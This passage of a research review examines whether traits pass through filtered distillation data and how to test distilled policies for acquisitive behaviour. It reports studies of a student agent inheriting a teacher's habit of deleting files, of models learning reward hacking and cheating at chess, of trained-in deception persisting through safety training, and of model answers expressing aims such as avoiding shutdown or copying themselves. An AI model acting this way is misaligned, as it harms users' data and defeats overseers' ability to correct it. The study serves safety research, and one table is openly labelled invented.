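| Lesson summary and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Lesson summary, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |
| Nothing (base model) | – | 48 |

The teacher succeeded in 49.3% of its attempts with lessons and in 22% without them. Without lessons, the four students did about as well as the teacher did without them, although all four had trained on moves the teacher made with lessons. With lessons, all four reached the level of the teacher with lessons. The untrained base model did about as well when given lessons, so training had no detectable benefit in that condition.

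The main registered test compared the student that produced everything with the one that produced only actions. They differed by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to 13. Tu had set 10 points as the smallest effect that would count, but found afterwards that a difference of less than about 14 could not have reached significance. He therefore withdraws the claim that lessons can go into the weights this way, but does not claim to have refuted it. A second registered test found a clear difference of 23 points between the student that produced everything, without lessons, and the student trained on reasoning and actions, with lessons. The latter student scored 34 points higher with lessons than without them, using the same weights. This is a cleaner comparison, but Tu had not registered it.

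To see what the students had learned, Tu measured how far to one side each model aimed on its first move. The teacher's aim averaged about 10.6 cm to one side of the arm's starting position without lessons, and about 7.1 cm to the same side with lessons in the later part of its run. All four students, including the one trained only on actions, picked up this shift, averaging about 7.1 to 8.2 cm. But they made much the same correction whether or not the cube's position called for it. The aim varied more from one attempt to the next when lessons were in the prompt.

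More variation could just be noise, so comparing each first move with the correction that the cube's position required gives stronger evidence. In the four runs that Tu later added to check this, all with lessons, the correlation between the two was 0.29 to 0.49. Without lessons, no student showed a positive correlation. Tu concludes that distillation passed on the teacher's average correction but not its corrections for particular situations.

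He limits this conclusion to one training recipe, with 992 successful steps as examples and a small adapter. More data or a larger adapter might have captured more. By the third move, two of the students adjusted in a way that resembled the corrections made with lessons. They could see the result of their earlier moves by then, so this doesn't show that they had absorbed the lessons. The lessons also came with pictures, and he can't separate their effects. Because of a fault in the simulator, long attempts continued with the cube in a new position, but leaving out successes after that point changed no verdict.

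On a second, harder task, lessons raised one student's successes only from 14 to 20 in 100, which could be chance. The store held 100 past attempts, compared with 547 in the first task, and lessons helped mostly when the arm started near its target. The student learned even the average correction only in part. Its average sideways aim was about 28% of the teacher's, after training on roughly half as many steps as in the first task.

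### When a network can learn to search

These cases suggest that a network can learn a search procedure if the training sequence includes the history on which each choice depended and the policy has access to such a history when it acts.

The expert-only network in Laskin and colleagues' experiments was trained without that history. It had the same design as the successful network and could see its own earlier episodes during the test, but it never learned what to do after a failure because its training data contained none.

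Tu's students had no such history when they acted. They may have learned to use lessons, but they were given none in the first tests. Putting the lessons back restored the situation-specific corrections without retraining. The study is only indirect evidence on search, because the lessons concern where to aim, not where to look next. It also doesn't show how a network learns to use lessons, because the base model could already do so before distillation.

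The condition needs looser wording to cover ASTEROID. Its expert ignores the student's history and chooses actions based on the goal's location, but the history is evidence about that location. The history therefore only has to help predict the expert's choice in the training data, even if it didn't cause it. This lets a developer train a searching policy without having a search to imitate.

The network can also write the history itself, as in Countdown, where each line of the search stays in the model's context while it writes the next. The chess network instead looks a few moves ahead within a single pass, without relying on a record of earlier tries.

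In either form, the record has to remain available to the policy. Poddar and colleagues point out that a policy that sees only its most recent episodes eventually loses access to an early failure and may then search the same place again, a problem that a program with an archive doesn't have.

Go-Explore's archive doesn't satisfy the condition because it contains no such history. To teach a network how Go-Explore picks cells, a developer would have to save each pick with the visit counts at that moment, and give the network current counts when it runs.

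Withholding the history works fairly well to keep a search procedure out of the weights, but it doesn't keep out habits. In Tu's study, all four students picked up the teacher's average shift, even though they acted without the lessons behind it. Gathering could pass on in the same way. Suppose a teacher picks up coins in three rooms out of ten, because its lessons mention a toll gate ahead. A student that clones its actions, but can't see the lessons or the gate, would learn to pick up coins about 30% of the time in any room, whether or not a toll gate lies ahead.

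## Explorer traits that pass through filtered data

Students can pick up a teacher's trait from data that researchers have filtered to exclude it, as several experiments since 2025 have found. A student that clones a coin-collecting teacher learns to collect coins because the teacher does so in the training data. Deleting every trajectory in which the teacher picks up an unnecessary coin and training on the rest may not prevent this. Exploration-Distillation also relies on filtering to keep out unwanted traits. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that their student gets the explorer's discoveries without its faults because the two models exchange filtered solutions and not weights.

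### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated their experiment, which works like this:

1. The researchers give a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls. They do this by further training or with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first).
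2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number lists.
3. A program removes any output that refers to the trait.
4. A student, which starts from the same model the teacher was made from, trains on the remaining data.
5. The researchers ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is. They compare it with a control student trained on lists from a model without the trait.

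In the reproduction, each student trained on 10,000 lists. One teacher's prompt expressed a love of Donald Trump, and that teacher's student, built on Qwen2.5-7B, named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A filter would have found little sign of a teacher's trait in the lists. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists, it scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50.

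The effect varies by animal and by model. Qwen students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and students built on Ministral-8B hardly changed. But an unchanged student doesn't show that the data are clean, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's prompt even from data that had little effect on students.

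A disposition to explore is very different from a favourite animal, but more complicated traits can pass too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activations so that it tried to cheat in every game against a chess engine. A student trained on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. In another experiment, a student learned part of an arbitrary mathematical function from such probabilities but none of it from text alone, which is all that explorers pass on in Exploration-Distillation.

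### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student have in common. Call these weights $\theta_0$, and suppose the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon d, \qquad d = -\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$$

Here $L_{\text{trait}}$ is a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger, $d$ is the direction in which it falls fastest, and $\varepsilon$ is small. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs $x$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs have shifted by about $\varepsilon J(x)d$, so a student that minimises half the squared difference takes a step in the direction

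$$s = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,d$$

and therefore

$$d \cdot s = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J(x)d\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the trait. If the teacher's outputs on the unrelated inputs have changed at all, a small enough step by the student strengthens the trait. This holds whatever the inputs are about, and the usual language-model loss gives the same result.

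A model with two weights shows how this works. Its output for an input $(a, b)$ is $w_1a + w_2b$, and the input $(1, 0)$ stands for a question about the trait. Teacher and student both start at weights $(0, 0)$. The teacher then moves to $(0.1, 0)$, which raises its answer to the trait question to 0.1. Its output on the unrelated input $(1, 2)$ is also 0.1. The student trains on that unrelated input until it matches the teacher's output. This moves its weights to $(0.02, 0.04)$ and raises its answer to the trait question from 0 to 0.02. A student that starts at $(0.3, 0)$ must lower its output on the unrelated input from 0.3 to 0.1, so it ends at $(0.26, -0.08)$ and its answer to the trait question falls from 0.3 to 0.26.

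The argument applies only to small steps. It applies when a filter removes prompts, since that changes only which inputs enter the average, but not when a filter selects among the teacher's answers, as a correctness filter does, because that changes what the student has to match.

Early experiments supported the argument. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original study a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) cite the same study's experiment with a small network for images of digits as showing that transfer can work without any meaningful content if both networks start from the same weights. Traits therefore seemed to pass only between models built on the same base model or closely matched ones.

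In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this shared-origin condition on small Pythia models that differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They trained thousands of student models per experimental condition and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than any control did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among these |
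|---|---:|---:|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even when the teacher and student share neither, far more students beat every control than expected by chance. A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference when the student learns from the teacher's text. The difference largely disappears when the student writes the text itself and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way.

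Nief, Fu and colleagues consider the effect fragile (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). They trained students with LoRA, a common type of adapter, and found that the effect depended on the adapter's size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model named it in 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

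### Safe trajectories from an agent that deletes things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested an agent's habits in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. Such habits are more like an acquisitive tendency than a preference for a particular animal is. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion, such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "remove" or "purge" or named a destructive tool, and trained a student on the rest. The teacher and student were both built on Llama-3.1-8B.

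The tests used ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file that the agent could delete, archive or flag for review. In the first test, the agent only stated a plan. In the second, it acted over several turns and could investigate first. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. Another learned from a teacher trained in the same format as the deleting teacher, but with a reversible action in place of every deletion.

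| Agent | Chose destruction first, plan only | Chose destruction first, several turns | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, same format | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the effect in the first test came from the student learning to write terse plans that commit immediately to one action, whatever the teacher's habits. That part mostly went away when agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the deletion habit remained. The student still complied at least 97% of the time on nearly all tests where the instructions forbade destruction.

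These results are noisy. Three training runs of the same student gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the first test. Qwen2.5-7B, a student from a different family, averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original model, but one of its three runs fell well below the original.

Dang and colleagues couldn't establish how the habit passed to the student. The plans' visible actions were, if anything, more cautious than those of the same-format control, so plain copying should have made the student more careful. The filter itself may be responsible. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, but at most three of the 400 from either control teacher. The surviving plans therefore covered an unusual selection of tasks, which someone reading them one at a time would not notice. In most conditions, students trained on more heavily filtered data deleted more. This is weak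 evidence that the filter was responsible, because a teacher with a stronger habit also loses more plans to the filter, and the pattern could be chance. When the researchers added a language model to check the filtered plans, it removed only one more, and the habit still passed to the student.

Habits that depend on a trigger seem harder to pass on. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete only after a certain phrase, and its students did not inherit the dependence on the phrase, though the teacher itself had learned the rule weakly. Dubiński and colleagues had partial success with a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A novelty-seeking explorer may well have such a habit, for instance one that appears only in unfamiliar surroundings.

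### Honest answers reached by suspect reasoning

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025), training a model only on honest solutions made reward hacking more common. Each coding problem included one faulty test, so a program could pass every test only by treating that test as a special case. GPT-4o-mini did this 28% of the time when the prompt included an instruction that encouraged it. The researchers kept 146 solutions that didn't special-case the faulty test, after removing a few cheats that the automatic check had missed. They then trained the same model on these solutions, with the encouraging instruction deleted from the prompt.

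On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on honest solutions instead lowered the cheating rate.

The written reasoning before each solution most likely carries the trait. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. A model trained on these texts learns to reason about passing the tests without being asked to, and sometimes acts on that reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Some cheated more than before this training and others less, but each cheated more when the instruction was missing from training than when it was present. Subliminal learning alone would not predict this, because it usually doesn't work between different models.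 The researchers haven't reported training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would test more directly whether the reasoning carries the trait. They also found the effect in only one kind of task.

### Which searches could pass on a trait

Go-Explore's original search has no network, so it shares no weights with the policy and has no learned disposition to pass on. The argument about small training steps therefore doesn't apply to it. GowU's search has a network that only rates states, so it has no learned way of acting either. Any bias in these programs can reach the policy only through the choice of trajectories. That choice can leave a pattern across the whole set of demonstrations, as Dang and colleagues' filter may have done, but the policy would learn the pattern by ordinary training on their contents.

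Exploration-Distillation, by contrast, meets the shared-origin condition almost perfectly, since explorer and student start from the same checkpoint in every round. It also resembles Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, because the explorer writes its solutions under an incentive that is absent when the student imitates them. If an explorer has learned to drop a working method and try an unusual one, solutions that do this still pass the correctness filter when they reach the right answer. Keeping only the shortest solution per problem probably removes many of these solutions, but it favours them when the unusual method is shorter.

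Other features of the method make hidden transfer less likely. The student trains on text without probabilities, and Punjwani and Goldblum list no adapters in their settings, so they probably train all the weights. The student also trains on at most 500 solutions per round. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that transfer strengthens as the dataset grows, and that repeating a small dataset is much less effective. But 500 solutions of 5,000 tokens each would contain 2.5 million tokens, far more than 10,000 short lists of numbers. Dang and colleagues trained their students on about 1,600 words on average.

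The novelty bonus typically made the explorers' reasoning less faithful, meaning that it supported the final answer less well. Punjwani and Goldblum report some evidence that the student did not inherit this fault. They did not test whether it inherited a preference for novelty itself.

A developer could weaken the hidden channel by starting the explorer from a different base model, or by having an unrelated model rewrite its solutions. Hadley and Gultepe cite experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But rewriting may not always be enough. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, artificial lists that kept only the teacher's number frequencies still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer. A faithful paraphrase would also keep the kind of reasoning that Azarbal and colleagues suspect of carrying traits.

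### Whether training on the task removes the trait

One could argue that these inherited traits matter little if the student later trains on the task's own reward. Traits that lower reward should then fade, much as detours tend to disappear in backward training.

Punjwani and Goldblum's own argument for separating the two models weakens this reply. If a reward for correct maths answers can't repair damage to abilities it doesn't measure, it also can't remove a disposition that doesn't lower the reward. Their length penalty begins only at about 26,000 tokens, so an unusual method that takes, say, 10,000 tokens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as the usual method that takes 5,000. The student's reinforcement learning stage also covers only 6,400 graded solutions, which gives a weak pressure little time to work.

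Training on reward can even introduce traits when the reward comes from another model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a language model used as a judge can pass a trait to a student through its scores, even though the student reads nothing the judge writes. A program that checks maths answers has no such traits to pass on.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether training on task reward removes a trait that came through filtered data. A commenter on Azarbal and colleagues' post proposed continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning, filtering out every cheating solution, and seeing whether the cheating persists. The nearest evidence comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Dang and colleagues, who found that deceptive behaviour they had deliberately trained into language models persisted through standard safety training. *On Mitigation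 of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) study ways to stop a trait from passing in the first place, rather than ways to remove it later. Exploration-Distillation would suit the missing experiment well because its student first imitates and then trains on reward. Researchers could measure the student's preference for unusual methods after each stage and compare it with that of a student whose explorer had no novelty bonus.

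## Testing a distilled policy for acquisitive behaviour

Two policies can earn the same task score even though only one of them would take a detour to pick up worthless coins. If the training mazes contain no coins, this habit doesn't affect the score there.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this precisely in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one of their environments, a mouse moves through a maze where the true goal is to reach the cheese and a proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best at the proxy goal is also best at the true goal, as when the cheese is in that corner. Training in such mazes never penalises heading for the corner.

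Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes distinguish the two goals, and that returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most $\alpha$ on average. With $\alpha = 0.01$, chance differences between training runs could easily hide the loss. After deployment, suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of the mazes distinguish the goals, and that pursuing the proxy reduces the return by more than $C$ in each. The policy then loses more than $\beta C$ on average, which is over 0.45 if $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that near-optimal training allows such a policy, but training won't necessarily produce one.

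A tester can also easily mistake good play for an acquisitive tendency. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), language agents lose power every turn, so they have to seek resources to stay alive. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to maximise their control over what happens next. These agents gather many different materials in Crafter, a survival game, but gathering serves that objective. The keys and treasure that Go-Explore's policies collect beyond the end of their demonstrations also serve the objective those policies were trained on.

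*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language agents, uses a stricter coding scheme that counts taking the minimum needed to survive as self-preservation and taking more than short-term survival requires as power-seeking. But a surplus can be sensible if resources may become scarce later, so a clear test needs items that have no use and take effort to fetch.

### Keys and chests

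Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a test of roughly this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded.

In the Keys and Chests environment, an agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

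In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The extra trips earned nothing and delayed the remaining reward. Occasionally the agent headed for the pictures of its own keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, leaving chests unopened.

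Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That works well when keys are scarce, because there is nearly always a chest for each key. They suggest that the agent learned this goal partly because it comes across keys more often than it earns rewards.

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, using PPO and a reward only for chests, without an archive, demonstrations or a novelty bonus. Acquisitive behaviour can therefore arise without an exploring outer loop, so finding that a distilled policy hoards keys doesn't show that the search caused it.

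The network also had no memory and saw one frame at a time. The agent's attempts to reach the inventory display suggest that it was responding to how keys look rather than saving them for later.

Langosco and colleagues report average rewards and describe the behaviour, but they don't count the surplus keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. They measured how many keys the agent carried on average. Carrying two or three can be efficient, because fetching several keys in one trip may open the chests sooner, but carrying more than three suggests that the agent collects too many. With ordinary training, the agent over-collected unless about 10% or more of the training mazes had plentiful keys.

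Other tasks need much less variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that hoards keys falls far short of the best return in a maze full of useless ones, so the method selects more such mazes. When given the exact best return, their most flexible version prevented over-collecting at every nonzero share of plentiful-key mazes they tried. When it had to estimate the best return from past attempts, it did worse in Keys and Chests than choosing mazes at random.

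### Goals left over from earlier training

Many distilled policies are trained in two stages, first on demonstrations and then on the task's reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether a goal learned in one stage of training persists through the next. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes, then trained copies of those agents to reach a different object.

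Afterwards they put each of 108 agents into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent, since a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out when fitting the scores. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them.

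In these runs, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so nothing penalised an attraction to the old one. A policy that first imitates a coin-collecting search and then trains in mazes without coins would similarly face no penalty for its attraction to coins. Backward training from a demonstration with coins in it penalises the habit more, since each detour for a coin delays the reward. However, Brown and Young used reinforcement learning in both stages, and a habit learned by imitation might fade faster or slower.

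### Language agents without a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put language agents into three text-based simulations and gave them no task. They let each agent take up to 100 steps and measured what share of a preset list of places, objects and possible actions it discovered.

Training on task rewards made the agents explore less. Average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Opus 4.5, the best explorer tested, reached 89.5%.

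These figures measure how well an agent explores when asked, because the agents were told to explore freely and gather as much useful information as possible. An agent with high coverage may just be following instructions. One with low coverage may lack skill, since *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that language models did worse than simple programs that balance exploring with using what they have found.

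Ye and colleagues also trained agents with an added reward for coverage, using one exploration attempt for every five task attempts. These agents succeeded more often on ordinary tasks than agents trained on tasks alone. With Qwen3-4B, the success rates were 77.2% and 73.9%. In failed attempts, 7.5% of their actions were information-seeking, compared with 1.0% for the task-only agents, and they repeated themselves much less.

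So a reward for exploring can change how an agent behaves on tasks that don't call for exploration. But looking around is reasonable when an attempt is going badly, and these diagnostics cover only failed attempts. An acquisitive tendency would show more clearly in successful attempts, if the agent kept searching after it had what it needed.

Another approach is to look for acquisitive reasoning in what a model writes. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 76 prompts to successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. A second model judged whether each answer expressed aims such as avoiding shutdown or making copies of itself. The share that did rose from 25.0% after supervised training to 38.2% after training on preferences and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% at the end.

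The peak at step 200 may be chance, since the checkpoints on either side scored 34.2% and 38.2%, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at step 200. The later fall is clearer, but part of it could come from the cap on response length, if the model learned to reason for longer and its later answers hit the cap before reaching a plan. Answers about acquiring resources are also weaker evidence of acquisitive behaviour than an agent actually taking them.

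### A test procedure

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared policies from search demonstrations, human demonstrations and novelty-bonus training at equal scores and then measured what each one gathers needlessly. This is a provisional finding, because such an experiment could easily exist under another name in robotics or game research. Ye and colleagues' study is the nearest, but it compares training rewards rather than sources of demonstrations. The full comparison could run like this:

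1. The researchers generate a large set of mazes with a reward only at the exit, and keep some of them for testing.
2. They train four groups of policies with the same network design. One group learns from a search program's demonstrations, one from people's demonstrations, one with a novelty bonus, and one from the exit reward alone.
3. They continue each run until it reaches a set score, and compare only policies that have reached it.
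4. They freeze the weights and disconnect the search program and the bonus.
5. They run every policy in pairs of unseen mazes that are identical except for one added temptation.

The fourth group is needed because of Keys and Chests. If policies trained on the exit reward alone gather just as much, the search has not increased gathering. If the policies are language models, the demonstrations should also come from an unrelated model, since traits can pass through filtered data when explorer and student share a starting point.

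It would be wise to test the novelty-bonus group at several checkpoints, because a single checkpoint could miss a habit that was strong a little earlier. *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021) reports that many behaviours emerge during curiosity-based training and then disappear as the bonus starts to reward other things.

The temptation can be a set of useless collectables a few steps off the route, or an opening into rooms of a kind the policy has never seen. In the second case, the exit should be in plain view so that the policy doesn't need to search for it.

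A separate test removes the reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) provides a precedent. It trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using only a curiosity bonus, then ran the policy unchanged on later levels. Switching off the reward does not change the behaviour of a frozen policy that sees only the screen, so the researchers have to remove the exit itself.

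The test is harder to interpret for a policy that receives its past rewards as input, like Laskin and colleagues' network. For such a policy, a run of zeros indicates that it hasn't found the goal yet, so a good search procedure would keep exploring. The test therefore can't distinguish the procedure from the tendency unless the policy's input also shows that there is no exit to find.

Three measurements cover most of what matters:

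$$\text{new cells per 1,000 steps} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{cells entered for the first time}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

$$\text{surplus items} = \text{items taken} - \text{items that could be of use}$$

$$\text{reward given up} = V_{\text{plain}} - V_{\text{tempting}}$$

Here $V_{\text{plain}}$ and $V_{\text{tempting}}$ are the same policy's average returns in the two versions of the mazes. Regret would also count ordinary mistakes. Using the policy's own return in the plain maze as the baseline removes most of their effect.

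An agent finds new cells more slowly as it explores more of a maze, so every policy should get the same number of steps. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) instead measures the share of the grid's cells that an agent has revealed, which is more convenient when mazes differ in size.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. The exit is worth 1, and each step multiplies its value by 0.99. One training maze in twenty contains five worthless coins, each two cells off the direct route, so fetching one adds four steps. In mazes without coins, all four groups take 26 steps to reach the exit, for a return of $0.99^{26} \approx 0.770$.

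The researchers then test the policies in unseen mazes that each contain five coins. In a separate test, they remove the exit and let each policy move for 200 steps.

| Training (invented results) | Coins taken | Steps to exit | Reward given up | New cells per 1,000 steps, exit removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search demonstrations | 2.0 | 34 | 0.059 | 150 |
| Human demonstrations | 0.5 | 28 | 0.015 | 140 |
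| Novelty bonus | 0.5 | 28 | 0.015 | 310 |
| Exit reward alone | 0.25 | 27 | 0.008 | 145 |

The policies trained on search demonstrations take four times as many coins as those trained on human ones. In training, this would have lowered their score by 0.059 in one maze out of twenty, or about 0.003 on average, so the groups' practically equal scores are unsurprising. The search-trained policies don't look for new places more than the others do. The novelty-bonus policies take few coins but enter new cells about twice as fast once the exit is gone.

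The coin-taking could come from how the search program defined a new state. To check, the researchers could repeat the search with cells that record only position and train new policies on the results. If the new policies took about 0.5 coins, the old definition would be the likely cause.

The same training procedure can produce very different habits from run to run, as Dang and colleagues found with their deleting agents. The number of training runs therefore matters more than the number of test mazes. Suppose that runs within a group differ with a standard deviation of 1 coin. The gap of 1.5 coins between the first two groups is then about 3.4 standard errors with ten runs per group, which is hard to attribute to chance, but only 1.8 with three runs per group.

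### Other explanations for gathering

A policy that sometimes acts at random will enter new cells and reach items by accident. For coins well off the route, the effect is tiny. If 5% of moves are random and there are four directions, a particular wrong move has a 1.25% chance at each step. Reaching a coin two cells away takes two such moves in a row, which has about a 1 in 6,400 chance. With five such coins, the policy would collect fewer than one coin per thousand attempts on average.

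New cells are much easier to reach by accident, so the table would also need a row for a policy that moves at random. Running each policy a second time, always taking its most probable action, would show how much of its wandering depends on chance.

Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal way to tell goal-directed movement from aimless movement. They compare how probable a trajectory is for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is for a device, meaning a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it. They applied this to made-up trajectories on a small grid. One that headed reliably for the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and one that mostly wandered had a 6.7% probability. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

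A person or a model can classify a language agent's unnecessary actions one by one. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) labels an action exploratory if it is a reasonable probe that gives the agent information, and noise if it repeats a failed attempt without a meaningful change. If an agent opened an empty drawer five times, the first time would be exploratory and the repeats would mostly be noise.

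Memorised routes can look like gathering too. A policy that learned a path that happened to pass a coin may follow it even when the coin is gone, so the researchers can remove the coin and see if the policy still makes the detour. Memorisation is a particular problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms and items have the same layout in every game.

Langosco and colleagues used a similar test in CoinRun, where the agent might have learned either to run to the wall at the end of the level or to run right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right.

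The groups should also train on equally varied layouts. In a replication of CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect them wherever they appeared. If the search program's demonstrations cover more layouts than the human ones, a difference in gathering might come from that variety rather than from the source of the demonstrations.

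Uncertainty about the goal is harder to rule out, because it can make gathering the right choice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that all-purpose resources such as money or energy help an agent with almost any aim, though it admits that this idealises somewhat. In the invented maze, fetching one coin lowers the return from 0.770 to 0.740. If there is a chance $q$ that the exit won't open without a coin, taking one is worthwhile when

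$$0.740 > 0.770\,(1-q)$$

which holds for any $q$ above about 4%. A policy that can look ahead might take a coin for just this reason, and an observer who knows that the exit is never locked would wrongly call it acquisitive.

Training can leave it unclear whether a policy gathers coins as a precaution or out of fixed habit. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that fits several goals equally well may result in goal misgeneralisation. So the test should show the policy the whole maze and let it reach the exit several times without coins before counting the coins it takes. A policy with memory that was gathering coins as a precaution should take fewer as the attempts go on, whereas one acting from habit would keep taking them. A policy without memory can't learn from those attempts, so the exit has to look unlocked in a way that the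 policy met during training.

It also helps to know the optimal moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's moves with optimal ones on grids of different sizes and with different numbers of obstacles. Making the same comparison with and without coins would separate detours for coins from mistakes the agent makes anyway.

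A language agent's prompt may include instructions to gather resources or explore. One of the Crafter tests in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) instructs the agent to advance by "strategically collecting resources, crafting tools, and overcoming environmental challenges". A prompt in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has a section headed "Exploration Mindset", which directs the agent to consider which parts of a grid it hasn't visited. These instructions suit their experiments, but an agent's behaviour when following them is not evidence of an acquisitive tendency in its weights.

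To check for a subtler influence of wording, Alparslan and colleagues labelled each of their prompts for harmful language, a socially beneficial setting, and presenting humans as an obstacle. These features explained about 15% of the variation in scores and didn't account for the fall between the first and last checkpoints. The same labels would be useful in a test of gathering, since a prompt can hint that supplies will run out without telling the agent to collect any.

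The simplest control is to run each policy under three prompts. One states only the task, one also asks for discoveries, and one says to take nothing that the task doesn't require. An agent that gathers only under the second prompt is following an instruction. If it also gathers under the first, the habit probably comes from its training. If it continues under the third, researchers should check that it understands which items the task requires before concluding that the habit overrides the instruction.
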